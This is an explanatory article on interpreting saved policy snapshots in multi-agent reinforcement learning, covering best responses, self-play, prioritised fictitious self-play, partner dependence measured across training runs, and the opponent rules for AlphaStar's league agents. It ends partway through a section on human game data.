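# Interpreting policy snapshots trained against co-evolving opponents

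## What is a policy snapshot, and what does it mean to explain one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers have used it to train programs for Go, poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, largely by having a program play copies of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the approach for drones that hunt a moving target, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points to recent work that trains language models this way.

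A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. It maps what the agent has observed so far to a probability for each available action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A snapshot, also called a checkpoint, is a copy of those parameters saved at some point during training, and it stays fixed while the policy continues to change.

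When an agent learns a fixed task, such as finding its way through a maze, anyone explaining a snapshot can examine the maze. This is harder when the agent's opponents are also learning, because the snapshot is partly a response to whatever they were doing at the time, and the saved parameters don't list those opponents. A later snapshot of the same agent may have been trained against opponents that played quite differently.

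### A game with three strategies

A small invented game can introduce the ideas from game theory. Two players each commit to one of three plans before the game begins. Rush attacks at once with a small army, Expand builds up the economy first, and Defend spends early resources on fortifications. If one player wins, the other loses. The table gives the chance that the plan in the row beats the plan in the column.

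| | against Rush | against Expand | against Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Expand | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Defend | 80% | 40% | 50% |

This kind of table is called a payoff matrix. Its rows and columns can also be trained policies, and researchers often fill one in by playing every snapshot against every other.

Each row of the table contains a figure below 50%, so no plan beats all the others. Rush beats Expand and Expand beats Defend, but Rush loses to Defend. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a game as non-transitive if there are three strategies where the first beats the second and the second beats the third, but the first does not beat the third. Strategies in a transitive game can be ranked from worst to best, but any ranking of these plans would mislead because the value of each depends on the opponent's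 plan.

The opponent mixture is the probability distribution from which an agent's opponents are drawn at a given time. A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against that mixture. If σ(*j*) is the probability of facing opponent *j*, and *u*(π, *j*) is the payoff of policy π against it, then a best response is any π that maximises the sum of σ(*j*) × *u*(π, *j*) over all opponents.

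Suppose the opponents play Rush 10% of the time, Expand 70% and Defend 20%. Rush wins 0.1 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 65% of its games, against 49% for Expand and 46% for Defend, so Rush is the best response. If the shares of Expand and Defend are swapped and the rules of the game stay the same, Rush falls to 35%, Defend wins 51%, and Expand becomes the best response with 54%.

In a real game nobody can work through the options like this, so the learner has to find a good reply by playing. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training methods for StarCraft II, explains that ordinary single-agent algorithms can work here because the learner can treat the opponent as part of the environment once the trainer has drawn one. The result is at most an approximate best response, and a snapshot saved halfway through training may fall short of even that.

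A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly mixed, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the invented game, the players have to mix, because if one always chose the same plan, the opponent could choose the plan that beats it. A player will mix all three plans only if each does equally well against the opponent's mixture. Otherwise, the player would gain by dropping the weaker ones. Because the game is symmetric, each plan's win rate at equilibrium must be 50%.

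Write *r*, *e* and *d* for the opponent's probabilities of Rush, Expand and Defend. Rush gains 30 percentage points over an even result against Expand and loses 30 against Defend, so it breaks even when *e* = *d*. Expand loses 30 points against Rush and gains only 10 against Defend, so it breaks even when *d* = 3*r*. As the three probabilities add up to one, the equilibrium is Rush 1/7, Expand 3/7 and Defend 3/7. Checking each plan against that mixture gives:

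- Rush: 1/7 × 50% + 3/7 × 80% + 3/7 × 20% = 50%
- Expand: 1/7 × 20% + 3/7 × 50% + 3/7 × 60% = 50%
- Defend: 1/7 × 80% + 3/7 × 40% + 3/7 × 50% = 50%

Rush is the rarest plan, even though it wins 80% of its games against Expand, because Expand has only a slight edge over Defend and a little Rush is enough to cancel it. If the opponent chose all three plans equally often, they would no longer be balanced, since Defend would win about 57% of its games.

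The equilibrium mixture wins half its games against every opponent, so it is safe but exploits no one. Pure Rush wins 65% of its games against the Expand players but loses 80% to anyone who switches to Defend. Murphy describes a standard measure of this weakness, exploitability, which is based on how well a policy does against a best response to it and is zero at a Nash equilibrium. A good record against the training opponents therefore does not show that a snapshot is near equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues note that the equilibrium is generally infeasible to compute for complex games anyway.

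### Where the opponents come from

In plain self-play, the agent trains against its own latest version. If each stage of training in the invented game runs until the agent finds a best response, an agent that starts with Rush will move to Defend, then to Expand, then back to Rush. Zhang and colleagues say that this scheme is effective in transitive games but can lead to cyclic learning in non-transitive ones. A snapshot from plain self-play is a response to one recent opponent and may have lost the skills that beat earlier ones.

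Fictitious self-play trains the agent against all its past versions, commonly drawn with equal probability. It descends from fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player responds to the average of the other's past play. When the third snapshot is trained, the pool holds one Rush and one Defend. Against this pool, Defend wins 65% of its games, Expand 40% and Rush 35%, so the agent stays with Defend, whereas plain self-play would have moved it to Expand. Expand becomes the better reply only when the pool holds more than six copies of Defend for each copy of Rush. Old opponents therefore continue to shape new snapshots, but Samvelyan (2024) points out in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that many games are played against opponents too weak for the agent to learn much from. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) addresses this by drawing past opponents with probabilities that depend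 on how often the agent beats them.

League training widens the pool from one agent's history to that of several. A league is a growing collection of learning agents and their frozen snapshots, from which the trainer draws opponents. The best-known case is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind presented in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the AlphaStar paper, describes a league of "continually adapting strategies and counter-strategies" and reports a rating above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The agents in that league added frozen copies of themselves from time to time, according to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), and different types of agent faced different parts of the collection. In the invented game, one agent might train against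 the whole league while another trains only to beat the first. If the first leans towards Expand, the second will learn to Rush. Two snapshots saved on the same day can therefore have trained against very different mixtures of opponents, and whoever interprets them needs to know which agent each came from.

Population-based training (PBT) trains several agents in parallel while weaker ones copy the parameters of stronger ones and vary their training settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune settings such as the learning rate during a run instead of fixing them beforehand. PBT does not require opponents, and the same paper applied it to machine translation, which has none. In a competitive game, researchers can combine it with any of the ways of choosing opponents described above. Two agents in the invented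 game might then both play Rush because one copied the other, even if only one trained against opponents who favoured Expand.

Some authors use the name "population based training" for something else. Murphy applies it to training against a population of different policies, and the definition doesn't include copying. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) lists a "population based training self-play" in which independent learners share a pool of opponents and draw those of similar skill. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) uses the name for a method that matches agents of similar rating and also has losing agents copy winning ones. The distinction matters for interpretation because a snapshot might differ from its predecessor if its opponents changed or if it received another agent's parameters. From here on, PBT means only the method with copying.

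### Behavioural, internal and functional explanations

People who ask for an explanation of a snapshot may want to know what the policy does, how its network produces that behaviour, or why the behaviour brought reward in training. For an example of each, suppose the two players in the invented game meet several times in a row, and the network receives the opponent's previous choice as input. (A policy for a repeated game may depend on earlier choices, as tit-for-tat does by copying the other player's last move.) A researcher has saved one snapshot and wants to explain its tendency to rush.

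A behavioural explanation is a claim about what the policy does, such as that the snapshot plays Rush at least 80% of the time after the opponent has played Expand. A researcher can test this with only a fixed-state probe, by giving the network the input "Expand" and reading off its probabilities. The test requires no knowledge of the training opponents or the network's internals, but the claim covers only the situations probed and doesn't explain why the policy behaves this way.

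An internal explanation is a claim about what the network represents and computes. For example, one unit might become active when the opponent's last choice was Expand, and its activity might raise the probability of Rush. Watching the unit while varying the input tests only the first part of the claim, since the unit could be active after Expand without affecting the choice. To test the second part, the researcher has to intervene, for example by holding the unit at zero and checking that the probability of Rush falls by at least half.

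A functional explanation identifies the opponents or rewards that made the behaviour advantageous. Perhaps the training opponents that had just played Expand usually played it again, and Rush was the best response to that. Studying the snapshot alone cannot establish this. The researcher needs the opponents, or at least records of their games. If those records show that after playing Expand the opponents next played Rush 10% of the time, Expand 70% and Defend 20%, the earlier arithmetic applies, and Rush was the best response, with a 65% win rate.

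That calculation shows that rushing was advantageous, but not that the agent learnt to rush for that reason. The habit could be left over from training against earlier opponents, or from human games if the developers first trained the network to imitate them, as AlphaStar's did. It would be much better evidence if a second agent trained against different opponents didn't develop the habit, though testing this requires another training run.

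### What it means to survive an update

An explanation survives an update if the same claim passes the same test on a later snapshot. An update here means further training, during which the agent and its opponents may both change. The researcher must fix the wording of the claim, the inputs and the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, a claim like "usually plays Rush" can be reinterpreted to fit almost any later policy. For a functional claim, running the same test means repeating the payoff calculation with the opponents that the later snapshot faces.

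The old snapshot does not change. If it played Rush after Expand when it was saved, it always will, and its hidden unit will keep working in the same way. Only its results can get worse, because they depend on the opponents it faces. It is still open whether claims about the old snapshot also hold for the new one, and the answer can differ among the three kinds of explanation.

The functional claim can fail while the behavioural and internal claims still pass their tests. Suppose the opponents learn to follow Expand with Defend, so that after an Expand they now play Rush 10% of the time, Expand 20% and Defend 70%. Rush wins only 35% of its games against them and is no longer the best response. A snapshot saved shortly after the shift may still rush as often as before, using the same unit, because training has not yet adjusted it to the opponents' new play.

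The internal claim can fail while the other two hold. Further training may spread the computation over other units without changing the output probabilities. The agent still rushes after Expand, and Rush is still the best response to the opponents' play, but holding the old unit at zero no longer makes a difference. A researcher who relied on that unit to monitor or suppress rushing would be targeting the wrong part of the network.

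The behavioural claim can fail on its own if the advantage of Rush merely shrinks. Suppose the opponents now follow Expand with Rush 10% of the time, Expand 50% and Defend 40%. Rush then wins 53% of its games, Expand 51% and Defend 48%. Rush is still the best response, but its lead is so small that training only weakly favours it, and the later snapshot rushes 60% of the time, below the 80% in the claim. The unit may still work as it did before, with the probability of Rush dropping from 60% to 25% when the researcher holds the unit at zero.

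## Why does a snapshot's behaviour depend on the opponents it trained against?

In the invented game, each player makes one choice, so one weighted average per plan was enough to find the best response. In a game like StarCraft, players make a long series of choices, each of which affects the situations that follow. Opponents matter for the same reason in such a game, but they affect the calculation at more points.

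### The learning problem with the opponents fixed

Researchers usually model such a game as a stochastic game. At each step the game is in some state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, and its opponents pick their actions, written together as *b*. The rules determine the agent's reward, *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*), and the probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) that the next state will be *s′*.

Suppose that the opponents have stopped learning, and let μ(*b* | *s*) be the probability that they choose *b* in state *s*. The agent does not control *b*, so its prospects depend on the averages over *b*:

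- *R̄*(*s*, *a*) = sum over *b* of μ(*b* | *s*) × *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*)
- *T̄*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = sum over *b* of μ(*b* | *s*) × *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*)

These two averages define a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls it the agent's "averaged" Markov decision process. Ordinary single-agent algorithms work on it.

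The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it:

*Q̄*(*s*, *a*) = *R̄*(*s*, *a*) + γ × sum over *s′* of *T̄*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × max over *a′* of *Q̄*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the maximum reflects the assumption that the agent plays as well as it can from then on. *R̄*, *T̄* and every later value on the right-hand side depend on the opponents' policy μ, so if μ changes, the best actions may change too. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the same equation for teams of cooperating agents and identifies the other agents' policies as the part that changes over time.

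The invented game has no later states, so the value of a plan is simply its win rate. Suppose that nobody plays Defend for the moment, and that a share *p* of the opponents rush while the rest expand. The three plans then win as follows:

- Rush: 0.5*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.3*p*
- Expand: 0.2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.3*p*
- Defend: 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.4*p*

Expand is always 30 points behind Rush. Rush and Defend do equally well when 0.8 − 0.3*p* = 0.4 + 0.4*p*, which gives *p* = 4/7, or about 57%. The best response is Rush below that share and Defend above it.

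| Share of opponents who rush | Rush wins | Expand wins | Defend wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 35% | 60% |
| 60% | 62% | 32% | 64% |

The win rates differ by only three or four points between the two rows, but the best response is a different plan. By contrast, the share of rushers could rise from 0% to 55% without changing the best response. The effect of a change in the opponents therefore depends on how close the agent is to a threshold where the best response switches, and cannot be judged from the size of the change alone.

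Most games also hide part of the state, and then what an observation means depends on the opponents' policies. Suppose that a scout finds an undefended base in 90% of games against opponents who expand and in 30% of games against opponents who rush. If half the opponents rush, only a quarter of the undefended bases belong to rushers, and the agent should attack, because Rush wins 72.5% of these games and Defend wins 50%. If 90% of the opponents rush, three quarters of the undefended bases belong to rushers. Defend then wins 70% and Rush 57.5%, so the agent should defend after the same observation. Foerster and colleagues extend their derivation to agents that see only part of the state. Besides the direct dependence on the other agents' policies, they find several terms that depend on those policies indirectly, and they believe these terms are intractable.

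### When the opponents learn too

*Gradient play in stochastic games* points out that the averaged problem is well defined only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. In multi-agent training, those policies usually change, and the agent's learning problem changes as a result, which researchers call non-stationarity.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu et al., 2021) describes training as a Markov chain of joint policies, where a joint policy is the set of all the agents' current policies. The agents play some games with one joint policy, then each agent uses those games to update its own parameters. The updated policies form the next joint policy, and the process repeats. Each joint policy depends only on the previous one and the games played with it. The problem each agent faces changes faster when the agents play fewer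 or shorter games between updates.

In such a chain, an early change affects everything after it. If one agent had played differently at the start, its opponents would have learnt from different games, and it would later have faced different opponents. A late snapshot's opponents therefore depend partly on the agent's own earlier play. Someone who attributes a snapshot's defensive habits to its aggressive opponents may have to add that those opponents became aggressive by training against an earlier version of the same agent.

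Kim and colleagues show how much this can matter in a very small game. Each of two players holds one number. The first player's payoff is the product of the two numbers, and the second player's is the negative of that product. The first player should raise its number if the other's is positive and lower it if the other's is negative, so the direction in which it learns depends entirely on its opponent. The researchers trained the first player to do well after both players had updated. When the training method ignored the first player's influence on the opponent's update, performance got worse as training went on. With a method that accounted for this influence, the first player settled on a winning strategy.

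### Three effects of a change in opponents

Changing the opponents can affect the parameters that training produces, the situations a frozen policy meets, and the return it earns. These effects are easy to confuse because each can make the agent seem to play differently.

Suppose the players in the invented game now meet for a match of five rounds and see each other's plan after every round. Half of the opponents rush in every round, and the other half expand in every round. An agent that trains against this pool long enough will open with Rush, which wins 65% of first rounds. The first round reveals the opponent's plan, so from the second round the agent defends against rushers and rushes against expanders, and it wins 80% of those rounds against either type. Over the match it wins 77% of its rounds.

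If we freeze this agent and make 90% of its opponents rushers, the snapshot plays Rush in 28% of all rounds, down from 60%, because it spends far more of its time in matches against rushers. Its reply to every possible history is the same as before, and a fixed-state probe would show this. Someone who only counted its choices would wrongly think that it had become more cautious.

Its win rate falls slightly, from 77% to 74.6%. The whole loss comes from the opening round, where Rush now wins only 53%. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change when other agents update, even if its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same.

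The parameters change only if training continues. With enough further training, the agent will learn to open with Defend, which wins 76% of first rounds against the new pool, and its average over the match will rise to 79.2%. A fixed-state probe of the opening move would then give a different result. The later replies need not change, because defending is the right response to a known rusher regardless of how common rushers are.

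These later replies also depend on the opponents because the agent has to encounter a situation to learn from it. *Gradient play in stochastic games* derives this for agents whose parameters are the probabilities of each action in each state. The gradient for an action is proportional to its averaged value multiplied by how often play reaches that state, which depends on everyone's policy. If the pool contained only expanders, the agent would never see a rusher after the first round and would get no training signal about how to respond to one. Its behaviour in that situation would be left over from earlier training or a side effect of what it had learnt elsewhere.

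*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how training opponents shape what agents learn. Its agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but in any single round each scores higher by defecting. The agents played half their training games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed players, whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed players, along with any pretraining on their games, agents with the same learning algorithms ended up defecting against each other.

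### Policies that adapt during a game

The agent in the five-round match stores two responses in one set of parameters and picks between them after seeing its opponent's first move. It can do this because its policy has a memory of earlier rounds. A policy without memory would have to play the same way against everyone and could do no better than 65% against the even pool.

Real policies often have this kind of memory. Lin and colleagues note that an agent may need the history of a game even when it can see the full current state, because the history contains evidence about the other agents' policies. In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) trained one network to respond to any mixture of a set of opponents. The network receives the assumed mixture as an input, then uses what happens during the game to narrow down which opponent it is facing. They tested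 it on a small version of goofspiel, a bidding card game for which they could calculate exact best responses, and its returns were close to the optimum against a range of mixtures.

A few games against one opponent may therefore show only one of a snapshot's responses. A researcher who watched the five-round agent play only expanders would see it rush in every game and wrongly report that it always rushes. A behavioural claim about a policy with memory has to specify what the opponent has done so far, as well as the current state of the game.

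Adaptation during a game can also protect a snapshot from a change in its opponents. In the five-round match, the agent lost less than three points from the shift to 90% rushers because it could recognise them after one round. But this protection extends only to opponents that resemble those in training, and an opponent can exploit the adaptation itself. Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against the fixed players until it could recognise each one and move to a best response within the game. They then froze it and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learnt to exploit the frozen agent's adaptation, pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the reward. The frozen agent was still adapting to its opponent as it had learnt to do, but this no longer benefited it.

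### Partners from another training run

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced joint policy correlation, a way to measure how much agents depend on their training partners in practice. They trained two agents together, each treating the other as part of its environment, and repeated the run several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run, and recorded the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 games.

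The results form a square table, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal and pairs that did not in the other cells. If *D* is the average on the diagonal and *O* the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is (*D* − *O*) / *D*.

The main test was Laser Tag, in which two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Each agent sees only part of the grid. In Gathering the agents collect apples, and in Pathfind each agent earns a reward when both have reached their destinations.

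| Game and map | Reward with training partner | Reward with partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser Tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

Differences in skill between the runs can't easily explain the losses. Each policy appears once on the diagonal and as often off it as any other policy, so a weak policy would pull down both averages. The remaining explanation is how well the two policies fit each other. On small4, the larger Laser Tag map, where agents see a smaller part of the map, policies that hadn't trained together earned less than a third of what training partners earned. Although these agents had learnt the same game with the same algorithm, much of what they had learnt was useful only with one particular partner.

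The loss almost disappeared in Gathering and Pathfind. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games need no coordination, so each policy works independently of the other. The strength of the dependence therefore varies between multi-agent games, and researchers have to measure it for the game they are studying. The measure shows that reward fell when policies that had not trained together were paired, but it doesn't identify which behaviours caused the fall.

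The researchers also tested whether a broader mixture of training opponents would help. They trained policies in ten levels above a random player, with each level learning against a mixture of policies from its own and lower levels. For a mixture of policies from different levels, the loss in Laser Tag fell to 5.5% on small2 and 15.0% on small4. For the top-level policy alone, which is closer to a single snapshot, the losses were 14.7% and 11.8%. The mixtures earned slightly less than the original agents with their training partners, but much more with strangers. On small4, for instance, the reward with strangers rose from 5.71 to 15.90.

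One possible reason is that the broader training taught the policies to adapt during a game. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this explanation for a separate experiment on a small poker game, where policies trained against mixtures did better against weak fixed opponents than policies from a version of fictitious self-play. They did not test the explanation directly.

### Similar win rates in Big 2

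A more recent result seems to point the other way. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game in which each player tries to get rid of their cards first. One agent trained only against its current policy, which filled all four seats. Another faced a mixture of its current policy and up to 20 saved snapshots. Patwa tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted player. An agent only as good as the scripted player would win 25% of the time.

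When playing Smart, the strongest scripted player, the agent trained against its current policy won 43.5% of its games and the agent trained against past snapshots won 40.6%. Patwa reads this as a small advantage for the current policy, and suggests that playing older snapshots wastes training time on mistakes the agent has already learnt to exploit. The 2.9-point gap is weak evidence by itself, because the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of 1,000 games is about 2.2 points, so luck in the test games could account for it. Current-policy training was also ahead against the two weaker scripted players, and again with a different learning algorithm. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the set-ups may have differed in more than their opponents. The agent could learn from every player's decisions when the current policy filled all four seats, whereas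 past snapshots contributed no training data.

The choice of opponents could still have had a large effect on what the agents learnt, because a win rate reduces thousands of decisions to one number, and very different policies can have the same win rate. In the invented game, when exactly 4/7 of the opponents rush and the rest expand, an agent that always rushes and an agent that always defends both win about 62.9% of their games, even though they never make the same choice. Against a pool of pure expanders, the first would win 80% and the second 40%.

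Patwa did not compare what the two Big 2 agents did in the same situations, and left games between independently trained agents to future work. The two may therefore play almost identically, or they may have quite different styles that work about equally well against Smart. Patwa's results don't really conflict with the Laser Tag results, because Lanctot and colleagues tested policies with policies from other runs, while Patwa tested agents against a scripted player that neither had trained with.

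### Approximate and late

A snapshot is at most an approximate best response to its opponents, so we cannot safely infer from its behaviour what those opponents were like.

Liu and colleagues define an approximate best response as a policy that does at least as well against the given opponents as the policy it started from. A policy can easily meet this definition even when a better response exists. Suppose that 60% of the opponents rush and an agent splits its own games evenly between Rush and Defend, winning 63%. If it moves to 60% Defend, it wins 63.2% and meets the definition, although pure Defend would win 64%. Someone inspecting the new policy would see it rush in 40% of its games, even though Defend is the better choice against these opponents.

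The Big 2 study contains a clearer case, an agent that Patwa trained only against Smart. With enough training, such an agent should in principle become a best response to Smart. But it won 37.8% of its games against Smart, so it was further from a best response than the agent trained only against itself, which won 43.5%. Patwa hypothesises that the agent explored too little because Smart, which never varies its play, kept leading games into the same few kinds of situation. The agent may also have had less training data, because it occupied only one of the four seats.

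Training settings also affect behaviour. Patwa's algorithm can include a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random. Without it, the agent often gave its favourite action a probability above 90%, even when the right choice was unclear. The win rate against Smart was 37.1% without the bonus and 43.5% with a moderate one, a larger difference than the one between training against current and past opponents. A snapshot may therefore mix its actions mainly because of the bonus, rather than because its opponents were unpredictable.

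A snapshot also lags behind its opponents, because it learnt from games that are already over. Kim and colleagues warn that an agent can constantly trail the others' current policies. Engineering choices can lengthen the delay. When Lanctot and colleagues trained their levels in parallel, each process used slightly outdated copies of the other policies. Many algorithms also use experience replay, which means they store past games and learn from them repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues explain that this causes problems when other agents are learning, since the stored games show how those agents used to play. They tried two remedies on small StarCraft battles. One gives a stored game less weight if the other agents have become less likely to act as they did in it. The other gives the network an extra input indicating the stored game's age.

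The invented game shows how large a lag can get. Suppose half the opponents rush at first, and the share rises by two percentage points with each update. The agent always finds the exact best response to the average of the last ten updates. After four updates, 58% of the opponents rush and Defend is the better plan. After seven, the share is 64%, but the ten-update average is only 55.6%, so the agent still rushes. It wins 60.8% of its games when it could win 65.6%. It switches to Defend at the eighth update, when 66% of its opponents rush. A snapshot saved at the seventh update would be a perfect response to a mixture of opponents that no longer exists, so its behaviour would look like an error in the records of games played at that update.

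## What is each kind of AlphaStar league agent a response to?

DeepMind's 2019 league had three types of learning agent, each with its own rules for choosing opponents. DeepMind published these rules, so a researcher can work out fairly precisely which opponents matter for each type.

### Twelve agents and almost 900 snapshots

A StarCraft II player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the league had four learning agents for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. Only the main agents were meant for use. The main exploiters trained to beat them, and the league exploiters trained to beat the whole league.

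All twelve agents started from networks trained to imitate human players. They then trained for 44 days, and by the end the league held almost 900 snapshots. A central coordinator assigned the matches and kept a running estimate of how often each agent beat each snapshot. It also periodically reset the exploiters' parameters to those learnt from human games.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
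|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% all past snapshots (PFSP), 15% forgotten main-agent snapshots and past main exploiters (PFSP) | The current main agents, plus their past snapshots while it is losing badly | All past snapshots (PFSP) |
| Saved | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every snapshot in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
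| Reset to human-trained parameters | Never | After every save | With 25% probability after each save |

A step is one decision by the agent. Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, so two billion steps took roughly 11 hours, and each main agent produced about two snapshots a day.

Self-play means games among the latest main agents of all three races, so a Zerg main agent also trained against the current Terran and Protoss ones. The "forgotten" snapshots were earlier main agents that the current one could no longer beat. When there were no forgotten snapshots or strong exploiters, the 15% went to self-play, which then made up half of the games.

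In the paper's summary of the method, main exploiters play only the current main agents, but the detailed rules add an exception. While a main exploiter wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it plays half its games against their past snapshots. An agent that nearly always loses learns little, and the older opponents are easier to start with.

Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. DeepMind's public account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares them to a friend who helps a StarCraft player practise. The friend plays a particular strategy to expose the player's flaws, even if it would lose to most other people.

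The league saved some exploiters because they had passed the 70% win-rate mark and others because they had run out of time. An exploiter that ran out of time may not have found a weakness, so the first thing to check about its snapshot is its win rates when it was saved.

### How PFSP chooses opponents

If *x*(*B*) is agent *A*'s win rate against snapshot *B*, then PFSP draws *B* with probability

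*P*(*B*) = *f*(*x*(*B*)) / sum over all candidates *C* of *f*(*x*(*C*))

AlphaStar used two versions of the weighting function *f*:

- *f*<sub>hard</sub>(*x*) = (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>, the default, favours the opponents that beat the agent most often.
- *f*<sub>var</sub>(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) favours opponents at about the agent's own level. Main exploiters used it, as did main agents that were struggling.

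The exponent *p* can be any positive number, and a higher *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The example below uses *p* = 2 and follows an agent that faces three frozen snapshots and then improves against one of them.

| | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's win rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight, (1 − *x*)² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Share of games | 1% | 28% | 71% |
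| Win rate after the improvement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New weight | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| New share of games | 3% | 83% | 13% |

The agent used to play mostly against snapshot 3 and now plays mostly against snapshot 2. None of the opponents has changed, and the agent does no better or worse against snapshot 2 than before. Its training objective has changed only because of its own progress, and this source of non-stationarity remains even when every opponent is frozen.

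The agent now gets much less practice at the skills that beat snapshot 3. If those skills fade until it wins only half of its games against that snapshot, snapshots 2 and 3 will each supply 49% of its opponents. Under *f*<sub>var</sub>, the improvement against snapshot 3 would not have changed the shares, because win rates of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same weight, 0.16. Snapshots 1, 2 and 3 would have supplied 18%, 50% and 32% of opponents both before and after.

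The default weighting pushes an agent to beat every opponent, whereas uniform sampling rewards a high average win rate. In the invented game, suppose the pool holds one frozen copy each of Rush, Expand and Defend, and the agent always defends. With uniform sampling, Defend is the best response, winning 57% of games, so training doesn't push the agent to change even though it loses 60% of its games to Expand. PFSP with exponent 2 would draw Expand 55% of the time, Defend 38% and Rush 6%. Against that mixture, Rush wins 55% of games and Defend only 46%, so training moves the agent away from Defend.

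PFSP also matches the main agent against rare exploits more often than uniform sampling would. Suppose a main agent wins 90% of its games against 899 snapshots, but only 10% against one new exploiter. Uniform sampling would give the exploiter about 0.1% of the games. With exponent 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.81 against a combined 8.99 for the others, so it gets 8.3% of the PFSP games. Once the agent wins 90% of its games against the exploiter too, that share drops to 0.1%.

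To reconstruct what a PFSP-trained agent was responding to, a researcher therefore needs both a list of the snapshots in the league and the agent's estimated win rates at the time, which the coordinator updated continuously.

### Which opponents explain which snapshot

A functional explanation of a main exploiter's behaviour has to refer to the main agents of a particular day. The exploiter returns to human-trained parameters after every save, and four billion steps take about 22 hours, so everything it has learnt from league opponents comes from that short run. Suppose a snapshot from day 20 always attacks early. A researcher might claim that early attacks won because the main agents of day 20 defended their bases poorly. They can test this by playing the exploiter against main-agent snapshots from before, during and after its run. If it wins only against those from around day 20, the result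 supports the claim. If it wins just as often against those from day 30, either the weakness lasted or the attack works for some more general reason.

A league exploiter's behaviour should instead exploit weaknesses that much of the league shares. To be saved early, it has to beat every snapshot in the league more than 70% of the time, so an explanation that mentions only one opponent is probably too narrow. The natural test is its win rate against each snapshot. DeepMind's researchers expected league exploiters to find strategies that no player in the league could beat, though they might have serious weaknesses of their own.

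The league exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset after each save, so it produces four snapshots on average between resets. The fourth may still have habits from the training that produced the first, when the league contained fewer snapshots and the agent's win rates were different. A researcher who looks only at the opponents since the last save could miss where those habits came from.

Main agents are the hardest to explain, because they never reset. A snapshot from day 44 comes from six weeks of training against itself, past snapshots and exploiters. Suppose it defends well against an attack that an exploiter introduced on day 15. By day 44 that exploiter may supply only 0.1% of the PFSP games, so someone who looked only at the current opponent mixture would see little reason for the defence. The explanation has to cover the mixture of opponents over the whole run.

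Even then, it may be impossible to attribute the defence to a single opponent. If several exploiters used similar attacks, the main agent might have learnt the same defence without any one of them. The day-15 exploiter becomes a more plausible cause if the defence first appears between two saved snapshots of the main agent and the main agent's win rate against that exploiter jumps between the same two. Only another training run without that exploiter would show whether it was necessary.

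### What human games explain

Some of a snapshot's behaviour comes from human games and has little to do with its opponents. AlphaStar first learnt from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then from 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting policy played better than 84% of ranked human players before league training began. Human games also influenced the agents during league training, in three ways.

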